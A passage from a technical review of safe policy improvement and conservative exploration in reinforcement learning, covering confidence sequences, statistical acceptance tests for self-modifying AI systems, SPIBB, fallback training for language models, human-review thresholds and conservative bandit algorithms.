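where V is a running sum of the squared errors in predicting each new estimate from the earlier ones. For V = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 2.5 times the margin of the t bound. The ratio is still only about 2.6 when V is a million, so permission to look as often as one likes costs a lot at first but hardly more later on.

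Each of the m policies gets its own confidence sequence at level δ/m. Molitor's method drops a policy once its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy's true value stays within its interval at all times. When this happens, no policy's lower bound exceeds the best policy's true value, and the best policy's upper bound is never below that value. The method therefore never drops the best policy.

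If Δ is the gap between the best policy and the runner-up, the number of records needed to single out the best grows roughly as

(ln m + ln ln(1/Δ)) / Δ²

The gap matters much more than the number of policies, as with single tests. A fallback scheme doesn't always have to wait this long, because it can replace the baseline as soon as one policy's lower bound exceeds the baseline's upper bound, even if several good policies remain.

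In simulations with ten policies, Molitor compared this method with a fixed sample large enough to find the best policy 90% of the time at a planned gap. Stopping early reduced the sample by an average of about 20% when the true gap was 25% larger than planned, and by about 60% to 80% when it was two to three times larger. The comparison favors early stopping, since a fixed design collects more data than it needs whenever the true gap is larger than expected.

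Molitor also reanalyzed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria, which compared seven ways of discouraging people from sharing misinformation with a control. The method dropped two of the seven after about 1,000 people, another after 4,000 and a fourth after 11,000. It dropped the control only after about 13,000. If the control had been the default policy, the evidence would have justified replacing it at that point. Three options remained at the end, including the two that the original study had found most effective.

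The guarantee requires the policies' true values to stay constant. People may tire of a message they see repeatedly, so this assumption could fail in the applications the method is meant for.

Tasks with many decisions per episode are harder. Stephan Bongers of the Dutch research institute CWI describes work in progress on confidence sequences for reinforcement learning in general. These sequences are asymptotic, so their error rate is only approximate, but they need weaker assumptions than exact ones.

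In the motivating example, a person has a friend's records of a simple grid game and wants to know whether a different strategy would do better. If the confidence intervals for the two strategies overlap, the person may collect more games and check again, which makes the sample size depend on the data. In repeated simulations of the grid game, the confidence sequence's chance of ever missing the true value stayed within the permitted error rate, while the ordinary interval's did not. A small grid is an easy test, though, and checking the data more often doesn't reduce the extreme weights that long episodes produce.

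### AI systems that modify themselves

Some AI systems revise their own prompts, code or training and keep the changes that seem to help. These systems repeat tests in both ways, since they propose one change after another and may test each one many times. The current version is the baseline, and whenever a change passes, the revised version becomes the new baseline.

In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after it has formally proved that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. With this method, SGM, the probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is at most δ.

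SGM fixes each candidate before collecting the data to test it, and tests attempt k at level δ/[k(k + 1)]. Failed attempts also use up their share of δ. One form of the test is an e-process that divides the initial stake among several values of λ, so nobody has to guess the best one. The system must not be able to change its evaluator, the test or the record of how much of δ it has used.

Wu and colleagues first tried SGM on a program that computes the area under a curve and adjusts how finely it divides the curve. They compared SGM with a simple rule that accepted any change that looked better on eight comparisons. In 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each, the simple rule accepted at least one change that was no improvement in 76.5% of runs. SGM never did, and it raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it used about nine times as many comparisons. Testing every change at 5%, without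 dividing δ, also produced no errors and gave slightly better results with fewer comparisons. With a stricter definition of success, even the simple rule made no errors.

A simulation with known effects shows the drawbacks of the lifetime limit more clearly. Testing each change at 5% led to an error in about 3.4% to 4% of the runs, compared with 0.2% or less for SGM. But nearly all of this difference came from changes with exactly zero effect, which do no harm. SGM also accepted fewer useful changes and ended with lower performance in all four settings, which outweighed the benefit of the lifetime guarantee in these experiments.

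The third experiment trained an image classifier. The first candidate, trained further at a lower learning rate, beat the current version by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 randomly drawn test images, and SGM accepted it. The second was 0.4 points better during development but showed no gain on 25,000 new draws, and SGM rejected it. On images held back until the end, the second candidate was only 0.04 points better than the version it would have replaced. These two attempts show that the procedure works in practice, but they are too few to estimate its error rate.

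Over a long run, the shrinking levels make improvements much harder to detect. In the simulation, a test using up to 512 observations detected a modest improvement 29% of the time at a level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level for the tenth attempt. No test could have detected it more than 14.6% of the time with that much data at that level. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the expected number of changes ever accepted is finite. Such a system eventually stops improving unless it can gather more evidence per attempt.

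Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, control a different quantity, the false evolution rate. This is the expected share of accepted updates that lower performance by at least a tolerated amount ε:

FER = E[ harmful updates accepted / max(1, all updates accepted) ]

It is a version of the false discovery rate from the previous section. It lets a system that makes many good updates also make a few bad ones, so the tests don't have to keep getting stricter.

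The TRUST method starts with a budget q. After accepting R updates, it tests the next one with an e-process at some level α and deducts α/(R + 1) from the budget. With q = 0.30 and equal deductions over 30 rounds, the e-process has to reach 100 for the first update to be accepted. After four acceptances, it has to reach only 20.

A harmful update passes with probability at most α. If it passes, the final number of accepted updates is at least R + 1, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the harmful share. Its expected contribution is thus at most its charge. The charges never add up to more than q, so the expected harmful share is guaranteed to be at most q. A language model may assign larger charges to candidates that look promising, and the guarantee holds even if it chooses them poorly.

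The experiments used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. The systems revised their own prompts, memory and workflow over 30 rounds, with five repetitions of each setting. Gao and colleagues counted every accepted update that failed to improve performance, even if the loss was smaller than ε:

| Rule for accepting updates | Share that were not improvements | Average final gain |
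|---|---|---|
| Accept anything that scores higher | 45.6% | 23.6 points |
| PACE, an e-process test that controls each round separately | 1.1% | 22.4 points |
| TRUST | 2.8% | 24.8 points |

TRUST had the largest average gain, but its lead over a simple rule that accepts every update with a higher score was small. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the updates that were real improvements, while the simple rule accepted 38% to 60%. TRUST had a clearer advantage in stability, as the largest drop in performance during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5 points for the simple rule.

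Two versions of SGM accepted only three updates in all their runs combined. This comparison puts SGM at a disadvantage because both versions used looser bounds than an e-process, so part of the difference may come from the bounds rather than the lifetime limit on errors.

TRUST draws its test questions from the same pool of 200 in every round, so it has the same problem as Daedalus2. It compensates by requiring more evidence from questions it has used before. Without this correction, 23% of the accepted updates in one setting were not improvements. The share fell to 10% with the default correction and to zero with a stronger one. The guarantee holds only if the correction is large enough, and Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right size from the data.

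The tolerance is also generous enough to allow a gradual decline. With ε set to 10 percentage points, ten accepted updates could each lose 5 points without any of them counting as harmful. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on medical software that calls this "bio-creep". SGM avoids it by requiring every change to be an improvement. TRUST's guarantee doesn't rule it out, although in the experiments the average drop was at most 0.27 points in any setting.

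## Falling back only where the data are thin

The tests described so far accept or reject a policy as a whole. If the learned policy is better than the baseline in some places and worse in others, accepting it means using it even where it is worse, and rejecting it means losing the gains where it is better. Suppose the robot makes half its deliveries in the old town, where the learned policy gains 0.12 over the baseline, and half in the suburbs, where it loses 0.02. The average gain is the usual 0.05, and the operators need 619 pairs of deliveries to detect it with 80% power.

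If the robot uses the learned policy only in the old town, the average gain rises to 0.06. The two policies are now identical in the suburbs, so deliveries there stop adding noise and the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.36. The test then needs only about 220 pairs.

This calculation assumes the operators know where the learned policy is better. They usually don't, so they need some other sign of where to trust it, such as how many times an action appears in the records.

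### Keeping the baseline for rarely tried actions

Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), the count-based method of Laroche and colleagues, builds a model of the environment from the records, using the average reward and the frequency of each next state. An action is rare in a state if it appears there fewer than N times in the records. In the strict version, rare actions keep the baseline's probabilities, and the remaining probability goes to the non-rare action with the highest estimated value.

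Suppose that in one state the robot can take the road, the park or the ferry, and that N = 10:

| | Road | Park | Ferry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Times tried | 50 | 30 | 4 |
| Estimated value | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| New probability, strict version | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| New probability, looser version | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The ferry is rare, so the strict version keeps its probability of 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to the park. The looser version only forbids raising a rare action's probability, so it drops the ferry, which has the lowest estimate.

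The two versions behave the same way when a rare action looks good. If the four ferry trips had gone well by luck and the estimate were 2.0, an ordinary learner would send every parcel by ferry, but both versions of SPIBB would still use the ferry 20% of the time and the park 80%.

Changing the policy in one state affects the value of every state that leads to it. The algorithm therefore recomputes the values and repeats the step in all states until the policy stops changing. This takes about as long as ordinary model-based learning.

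Like importance sampling, SPIBB needs a baseline that sometimes takes different actions in the same state. If the baseline always takes the same action in a state, SPIBB copies its zero probability for every other action, so the new policy can't differ there.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The strict version comes with a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected return is at most ζ below the baseline's, where

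ζ = 4V/(1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

Here S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and V is the largest possible return. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the model built from the records.

The proof treats the copied actions as part of the environment. Both policies take a rare action equally often, so the learner doesn't need to estimate its effect separately. It only needs to estimate what happens, on average, between one well-tried action and the next, and the data contain at least N examples of that. This works only if the baseline collected the data, since another policy would have taken the rare actions in different proportions. The looser version has no such proof because it may drop an action based on a few visits.

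The guarantee requires far more data than people use in practice. Laroche and colleagues mainly tested the method on a grid with 25 states, four actions, γ = 0.95 and a maximum return of 1. The baseline scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. Even if the estimated gain were the full 0.2, ruling out a loss at δ = 0.05 would require an N of about 8.2 million. The main experiments used values between 5 and 20. At N = 20, the formula allows a loss of about 128 when the baseline has only 0.4 to lose, so the theorem provides no useful guarantee for the policies in those experiments.

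Much of this comes from covering the worst case. The factor 2^S allows for every way in which the estimated next-state frequencies could be wrong, and it accounts for two-thirds of the logarithm. If operators set N to 8.2 million, every action would count as rare and SPIBB would return the baseline unchanged. In practice, they have to tune N, using higher values for more caution.

The formula compares well with importance sampling on long tasks. For a fixed V, the required N grows with the square of the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ), while the data needed for importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

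### What happened in the benchmarks

Laroche and colleagues repeated the grid experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset each time, and measured the average score over all runs and over the worst 1%. An ordinary learner that relied on its model everywhere beat the baseline on average, but fairly often produced a disastrous policy. This sometimes happened even with large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared in the data only once or twice.

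The looser version of SPIBB stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs and had one of the two best averages. The strict version was slightly behind and fell below the baseline only with a low N and ten recorded episodes. The 2015 algorithm from *High Confidence Policy Improvement* was nearly safe but stayed further from the best possible score.

The version without a proof did better because a competent baseline seldom takes bad actions, so a rare action is more likely to be bad than good, and dropping it is usually right. When the researchers collected the data with a random policy instead, rarity no longer indicated a bad action, and the strict version did slightly better.

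How much this caution helps depends on how good the baseline is. In randomly generated tasks with 50 states, a weak baseline was so easy to improve that the ordinary learner scored higher on average than SPIBB and was safer, though SPIBB caught up on larger datasets. With a nearly optimal baseline, only the two SPIBB versions were safe.

Counting fails when no state occurs twice, as in a task with continuous positions and speeds. For a simulated helicopter, the researchers replaced the count with a sum of similarities. Each record of the same action adds 1 minus the distance between its state and the current one, or 0 if that distance is above 1. A standard neural-network learner did worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs got the lowest possible score. With the similarity rule and N of at least 8, the new policy beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of runs. This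 is good evidence that the idea can work beyond small grids, but distance between states is meaningful in this task, and camera images would need a different measure. The guarantee does not cover either case.

### Softer limits

A hard threshold treats an action with nine records as unknown and one with ten as fully known. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, give each state a budget ε for changes instead:

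Σₐ e(s, a) × |π_new(a | s) − π_baseline(a | s)| ≤ ε

The error term e(s, a) shrinks with the square root of the count, so changing the probability of a rare action uses more of the budget.

In the robot's example, suppose e is 1/√count and the budget is 0.2. Moving all of the ferry's probability to the park uses 0.2 × (0.50 + 0.18), or about 0.14, of the budget, because the sum counts both the ferry's fall and the park's rise. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move another 0.2 of probability from the road to the park. The new policy takes the road with probability 0.30 and the park with probability 0.70, and it never takes the ferry.

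This version beat SPIBB in average score and in its worst runs, on random tasks with a strong baseline and on the helicopter task. It also takes a risk that SPIBB doesn't allow, because it can slightly raise the probability of a rare action that looks good. The safety bound for the full algorithm requires an assumption about the environment's unknown transition probabilities, so the experiments are a better reason to use it than the theory.

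*Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) extends the soft version to several rewards. The operators choose how much weight each reward gets, but in every state the new policy must also appear at least as good as the baseline on each reward separately. If one reward measures delivery scores and another records scratched cars, a careless choice of weights can't produce a policy that appears to save time by scratching more cars. Adding rewards barely widens the error terms, which grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rewards.

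Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, point out that the classical methods need records of every action in every state, which is impossible for large tasks. Their algorithm learns by interacting with the environment, and limits the size of each policy update instead of counting records. An action's new probability must lie between 2 − C and C times its old probability, so with C = 1.2, a probability of 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6 after one update. Small updates keep the agent in situations that its learned model of the environment covers well. On a benchmark of 57 Atari games, the algorithm matched or exceeded strong standard algorithms. But each update starts from the latest policy, so many small updates can move the policy far from the original, and the algorithm never returns control to a trusted baseline.

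### Cases on which good policies disagree

Counts are also of little help when every case is different, as patients are. Sawarni and colleagues hand a case to the baseline when policies that fit the data about equally well disagree about it. Their method covers one-off choices between two options. Suppose the robot has to choose between the road and the park for each parcel, and considers only rules based on weight. The learner works as follows:

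1. On half of the training data, find the rule with the highest estimated reward. Say it sends parcels under 5 kg through the park.
2. List the other rules whose estimated reward is too close to tell apart from the best. One of them might have a cutoff of 7 kg.
3. Turn each of these into a rule that abstains wherever it disagrees with the best one. The 7 kg rule would abstain on parcels between 5 and 7 kg.
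4. On the other half of the data, pick the abstaining rule with the highest score. Each abstention earns the average reward of the two options plus a small bonus p.

The bonus p controls how readily the rule abstains. The better option beats the average of the two by half the difference between them, so abstaining is better when that difference is less than 2p, or 0.10 if p = 0.05. The learner never has to estimate the difference for an individual case, which would often be harder than finding a good rule.

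The bonus exists only during training, and a real robot still has to take one route or the other. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use the baseline's action wherever the rule abstains. But training selects those cases without accounting for how well the baseline handles them, so the combination needs its own deployment test. The researchers train one candidate for each of five bonuses between 0 and 0.2, test the candidates in order on separate data with a Bonferroni correction, and adopt the first that passes. As in the old-town example, leaving cases to the baseline also makes the test less noisy.

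They tested the abstaining method on synthetic data with between 200 and 5,000 records. Each record had five random characteristics, and treatment helped when the first two added up to more than 1 and did harm otherwise. They compared the method with two versions of *High Confidence Policy Improvement* and with a simpler method that tests the rule with the highest estimated reward, without abstaining. The abstaining method kept its errors within the permitted 5%. With 1,000 records or more, it also found improvements most often, and the policies it adopted had the largest average gain. With 500 or fewer, the simpler method did better.

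The likely reason is that abstention needs more data. The learner has to split its training data in half, and testing five candidates raises the threshold for passing from 1.64 to 2.33 standard errors. The comparison with the simpler method is more informative because it shows what abstention itself contributes. But it was made under easy conditions, with one decision per case and known probabilities for each treatment, so it gives little indication of how abstention would work over the forty decisions of a delivery. The theory also assumes rewards between 0 and 1 (a later section covers abstention when a mistake can lead to a loss of any size).

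If abstaining means tossing a coin between the two options, it also protects against shifts in outcomes after the data were collected. If those shifts could total up to α, a rule that commits to one option can lose the full α, while a coin toss loses at most α/2. Sawarni and colleagues prove that planning for this worst case is the same as training with a bonus of α/2. A baseline doesn't automatically provide this protection, because it usually commits to one option too.

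### Training a model to fall back

Another approach lets the learned policy decide when to fall back, and rewards it for doing so when it would otherwise fail. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a reward of 1 for a success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error. An attempt that succeeds with probability q earns q on average, so the best policy attempts a task when q is above c and falls back when q is below c.

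Training often fails to find that policy. An untrained model seldom succeeds, so falling back earns more reward on almost every task, and training makes it more likely. Once the model nearly always falls back, it attempts tasks too rarely to learn how to succeed. The training signal also shrinks in proportion to the probability of not falling back, so the model keeps falling back.

The researchers used a maze task with a small neural network to show how narrow the range of workable fallback rewards can be. The network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or go to an easily reached safe square. With a fallback reward of 0.1, it almost never chose the safe square. With 0.2, it still reached the goal some of the time but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 upward, it went to the safe square every time. Language models also ended up always falling back at the only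 values reported, 0.4 for mathematics and 0.5 for the puzzle game Minesweeper.

Their remedy, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes to

(1 − c) × ln P(success) + c × ln(1 − P(error))

As the probability of success approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the pressure to attempt the task doesn't fade. This can lead to many errors. For example, if attempts succeed 10% of the time and c = 0.4, the original scheme would favor always falling back. If the success rate of attempts stays fixed, the new objective is highest when the model attempts the task two-thirds of the time, which makes 60% of its responses errors. More generally, its optimum allows an error probability of up to 1 − c on any single task, so developers who want caution need a high c.

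When fallback earned a reward of c = 0.8, a 4-billion-parameter model gave wrong answers to 8.9% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.1% when fallback earned nothing. Its success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points, so nearly all the answers that fallback replaced were wrong. In Minesweeper, where fallback meant surviving without finishing the board, c = 0.5 cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised success from 67.4% to 77.4%. Arora and colleagues suggest that the safer positions were also easier to finish from.

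These gains are large, but the method doesn't fix an error rate in advance. SPIBB falls back based on a count that the learner can't influence, whereas here the network whose competence is in doubt also determines when to fall back. Some of the caution did carry over from mathematics to unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine. Operators would still need to test the trained model, including its fallback behavior, on the kind of task it will face.

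### Sending uncertain cases to people

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, test a fallback rule of this kind. Their framework, READY, comes from the data company Scale AI. In the main example, AI agents read hospital records and answer audit questions, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each agent also states its confidence. An answer at or above a confidence threshold stands, and the rest go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

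share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × accuracy of reviewers

The researchers used 375 cases to choose each agent's threshold, picking the one that sent the fewest cases to people while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target. They then fixed the threshold and computed a 95% lower bound on reliability from 375 other cases. The rule qualified if this bound reached the target. The margin allows for the chance that the chosen threshold looked best partly by luck. Across a range of targets, 95% of the rules qualified with the margin, compared with 46% without it.

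At a target of 76%, two models with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of help. Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time on its own and GPT-5.4 72.8%, but the first sent 29.6% of cases to people and the second 39.2%. Claude's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Its accepted answers were 83.7% accurate, and the researchers assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, so the estimated reliability was

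0.704 × 0.837 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 0.856

with a lower bound of 0.826.

Fifteen of the 16 systems qualified, but Gemini-3.1-Pro did so only by sending every case to people. Its confidence took just five values, which left few thresholds to choose from, and only full review met the requirement. GLM-5.2 failed because it sent only 10.9% of cases to people. Its estimated reliability was just above the target at 76.2%, but the lower bound was 72.5%.

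The assumed 90% accuracy for reviewers is the weakest part of the calculation. No clinician reviewed the cases for this study, and the lower bound accounts for uncertainty only in the accepted answers. Reviewers get the cases the agents were least sure about, which may be harder for people too. Claude Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right 67.7% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna would fail if they were right less than 89% of the time.

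The target is also much lower than the fallback's performance. If clinicians would otherwise handle every case, the baseline is their assumed 90% accuracy. Accepted answers were less accurate than that at every threshold the researchers observed, so none of the 16 systems would pass a test that required an improvement over the baseline. A system that qualifies under READY can save some of an organization's clinicians' time at a level of reliability the organization has decided to accept.

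## What falling back costs in regret

Operators who keep a baseline when the learned policy is better lose the difference on every later episode. If they adopt a learned policy that is worse, they lose the difference the other way round. The expected regret of a test is therefore

chance of the wrong decision × difference between the policies × number of later episodes

### The regret of a single test

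Suppose the robot's operators test the learned policy on 619 pairs of deliveries at δ = 0.05, then make 10,000 more deliveries with whichever policy the test selects. If the true gain is 0.05, the test has 80% power, so the expected loss is 0.2 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 100 points. The table compares this test with a simpler rule, which adopts whichever policy had the higher average:

| True gain | Wrong decisions, 5% test | Points lost | Wrong decisions, higher average | Points lost |
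|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 100 | 0.6% | 3 |
| 0.025 | 66% | 164 | 11% | 27 |
| 0.01 | 87% | 87 | 31% | 31 |
| −0.025 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 11% | 27 |

The loss is highest for medium-sized gains, because the test seldom misses large gains, and the tiny gains it usually misses add little to the loss. With the 5% test, the loss peaks at about 168 points, when the true gain is 0.029 and the test misses it 57% of the time.

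### Whether to weigh the two errors equally

In every row of the table except the last, the 5% test looks like a poor way to choose a policy. The economists Charles Manski and Aleksey Tetenov have made this objection to the same kind of test in medical trials. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that researchers usually allow a 5% chance of a type I error and a 10% to 20% chance of a type II error, but that these figures have no basis in the theory of hypothesis testing. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) adds that a test's error rates don't reflect how serious each error is.

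Manski and Tetenov prefer the minimax-regret criterion. They find each decision rule's greatest expected loss, or regret, across the possible true differences between the options, and choose the rule for which it is smallest. In a trial with two equal groups, that rule adopts the option with the higher average. The robot's operators would then lose at most about 34 points in expectation, compared with 168 for the 5% test. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) describes a similar gap for a trial with 145 patients per treatment. The test's regret peaks at a true difference of about 0.08, where it errs about 60% of the time. The higher-average rule's regret peaks at about 0.03, where it errs about 35% of the time. Multiplying each difference by its error rate gives a worst-case loss per patient of roughly 0.05 for the test and 0.01 for the higher-average rule.

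One reply is that some operators do care more about harm than about lost benefit. A hospital may have to answer for patients a new policy injures, but rarely for those it could have helped. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) describes how Tetenov extended the criterion in 2012 to cover such preferences. The decision maker gives extra weight to losses from type I errors, then minimizes the larger of the worst-case weighted losses from type I and type II errors. If the estimate is normally distributed, the best rule is again to adopt the new option when its estimated gain exceeds a threshold, so every δ below 50% corresponds to some weight.

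For the robot, the worst expected loss from a false deployment is 1.6 points under the 5% test, against 168 from a missed improvement. The test is therefore the right choice for operators who consider a point lost through false deployment about 100 times as bad as a point lost through missed improvement. Operators who consider it ten times as bad should set δ at about 20%, which makes the two worst cases about 9 and 89 points. So the objection tells against choosing 5% out of habit more than it tells against testing. (A weight of 100 may even be too low when mistakes can cause losses without limit, which the next section covers.)

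### Paying for trials out of a budget

When a single test permanently decides which policy to use, the regret from a wrong decision grows with every further delivery. Operators can avoid this by continuing to try alternatives while relying on the baseline for most of the reward, but they then have to decide how much reward to risk on these trials.

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study this question for multi-armed bandits, tasks in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward of the one it picked. Their example is a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its website but can't afford to fall more than 10% behind its current revenue at any time. In general, the learner must satisfy

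μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) × t × μ₀ for every round t

where μ(a) is the average reward of action a, μ₀ is the baseline's average reward and α is the permitted shortfall. The budget is the amount by which the left side exceeds the right.

Suppose μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, so the learner has to average at least 0.45. Each baseline play adds 0.05 to the budget. An unknown action might earn nothing, which would reduce the budget by 0.45, so the learner must play the baseline nine times before it can try an unknown action once.

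Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, modifies a standard method that always plays the action with the highest upper confidence bound. In each round it works as follows:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each action's average reward. The intervals are wide enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, they all hold in every round.
2. Find the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Add up the lower bounds of all the actions played so far and of this one, and subtract (1 − α)μ₀ for every round, including this one.
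4. If the result is at least zero, play the action. Otherwise, play the baseline.

Most of the regret from falling back comes early. Suppose a single alternative has a true average of 0.6, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the observed average stays at 0.6 throughout. With δ = 0.05 and the simplest intervals in the paper, the alternative's lower bound stays at zero for about the first 90 trials, each of which requires nine baseline plays. Later trials require fewer, because the lower bound rises and step 3 also revalues the earlier trials. After about 1,460 baseline plays, the learner can play the alternative from then on. By that point it has lost about 146 points through caution, and this loss doesn't grow with further play.

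The theorem for Conservative UCB assumes average rewards between 0 and 1 and noise no more extreme than a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Let K be the number of alternatives, Δᵢ the gap between action i and the best action, Δ₀ the baseline's gap, and L = 2 ln(Kn³/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, for every number of rounds n, the constraint holds in every round up to n and the regret is at most

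Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) × Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

The first sum covers the alternatives that are worse than the best action, and the second covers all K alternatives. In the worst case, the bound grows in proportion to

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

The first term is the usual regret of learning without a constraint. The second is the extra regret the constraint adds, which grows only with the logarithm of n. If the learner doesn't know the baseline's average in advance, the 6 in the bound becomes a 7.

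These formulas show how regret grows but are too loose to predict its size. In the example with one alternative, the bound on regret over 10,000 rounds is about 7,400 points, but always playing the baseline would lose only 1,000.

A more obvious plan, which Wu, Shariff and colleagues call BudgetFirst, is to play only the baseline until the budget covers the most an ordinary learner could lose over the whole run. That maximum loss grows with √(Kn), so this phase lasts roughly √(Kn)/(αμ₀) rounds, each of which adds regret if the baseline isn't the best action. BudgetFirst therefore multiplies the ordinary regret by about 1/(αμ₀), or 20 in the example, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a penalty to it. With four alternatives and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret would be 40,000 for BudgetFirst and 2,080 for Conservative UCB.

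No algorithm can avoid the additive penalty. The lower bound applies to any algorithm whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n, whatever the alternatives' average rewards. For some set of alternatives with normally distributed rewards and a standard deviation of 1, its expected regret is at least

max( K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) )

provided that μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ are both at least max(1/(2√α), √(e + ½)) × √(K/n). With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, this condition requires 52 rounds. The lower bound agrees with Conservative UCB's worst-case guarantee except for constants and logarithms. It also assumes only that the algorithm satisfies the constraint in the last round, so demanding it in every round doesn't change how the worst-case regret grows.

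In one simulation, the baseline had a mean reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. An algorithm that had to satisfy the constraint only at the end had low regret but broke the constraint in the early rounds. Conservative UCB, with α = 0.1, eventually did nearly as well as the unconstrained method.

### When exploration changes the state

In a bandit, the effect of a bad choice ends with its reward, but the robot's choices also determine where it goes next. If it tries the ferry and gets stuck on an island, following the baseline from there may earn much less than following it in town. The constraint compares the robot with one that followed the baseline from the start, so after the robot falls back, its budget may not recover and may even keep shrinking.

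Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extend the budget idea to tasks with states. They consider four ways to define the constraint:

- **Long-run averages.** These ignore what a policy earns before it settles into its usual pattern, which may take a long time from a bad state.
- **Rewards received.** No algorithm can guarantee these, because even the best policy can be unlucky.
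- **Expected rewards over every course that learning could take.** The learner experiences only one such course, so it can't estimate this average reliably.
- **Expected rewards of the policies used so far, in the order in which the learner used them.** The learner can bound these from its data, so the paper adopts this version.

The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment consistent with the data. It finds the policy that would do best under the most favorable model, then evaluates that policy under the least favorable one. If the constraint would still hold, the policy runs for a while; otherwise the baseline runs. Each such period can be at most one step longer than the last, which limits how much a bad policy can lose before the next check.

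The budget also has to allow for the state in which each policy starts. If a policy's long-run average reward is g per step, its expected reward over t steps lies between

t × g − span and t × g + span

where the span measures how much the starting state can matter. CUCRL2 subtracts a span for every period, so frequent switching uses up the budget.

The guarantee requires the environment to be ergodic, which here means that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other. This rules out regions that the agent can enter but not leave. The guarantee also assumes that the operators know the baseline's long-run average reward and how its reward depends on the starting state. They could estimate both from past data on the baseline, and the paper outlines a more pessimistic version for operators who can't.

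With high probability, CUCRL2 satisfies the constraint at every step, and its regret over T steps grows with √T, as it does for the same algorithm without the constraint. But the number of steps under the baseline can now grow with √T too, rather than with a logarithm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the leading part of its bound is

(D + U + span) × √(SAT) / (αg)

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and g and the span belong to the baseline. D is the longest expected journey between two states when the robot takes the best route, and U is the longest under any policy at all. If some policy boards the ferry back only once a year, U is about a year. The algorithm needs U because it must bound the rewards of whatever policies it has tried. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether a better method could avoid this.

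Resetting after each episode removes much of the difficulty. If every delivery starts at the same depot, a bad delivery can't spoil the next one, and each delivery under the baseline adds to the budget again. For tasks like this, the number of episodes in which the paper's other algorithm uses the baseline grows only logarithmically.

The main experiment used an inventory problem in which the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. In 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2 always satisfied the constraint. The unconstrained algorithm often broke it during the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. The researchers re-evaluated old policies with new data to estimate the budget more accurately, but their regret proof doesn't cover this change.

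### A limit on every episode

A budget allows one terrible delivery if enough others go well. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) rules this out by limiting the loss in each episode. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every episode must have an expected return no more than κ below the baseline's.

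Suppose the robot's operators choose κ = 0.02, so every delivery must have an expected score of at least 0.58. They know that the baseline scores 0.60, but the learned policy's lower bound is still zero. The EpsMix algorithm tosses a weighted coin before each delivery. It can give the learned policy a probability of 1/30, because

(1/30) × 0 + (29/30) × 0.60 = 0.58

A cumulative constraint would permit trials at the same rate, one for every 29 baseline deliveries. But it would also allow ten trials in a row after 290 baseline deliveries, whereas EpsMix makes a new random draw for each delivery.

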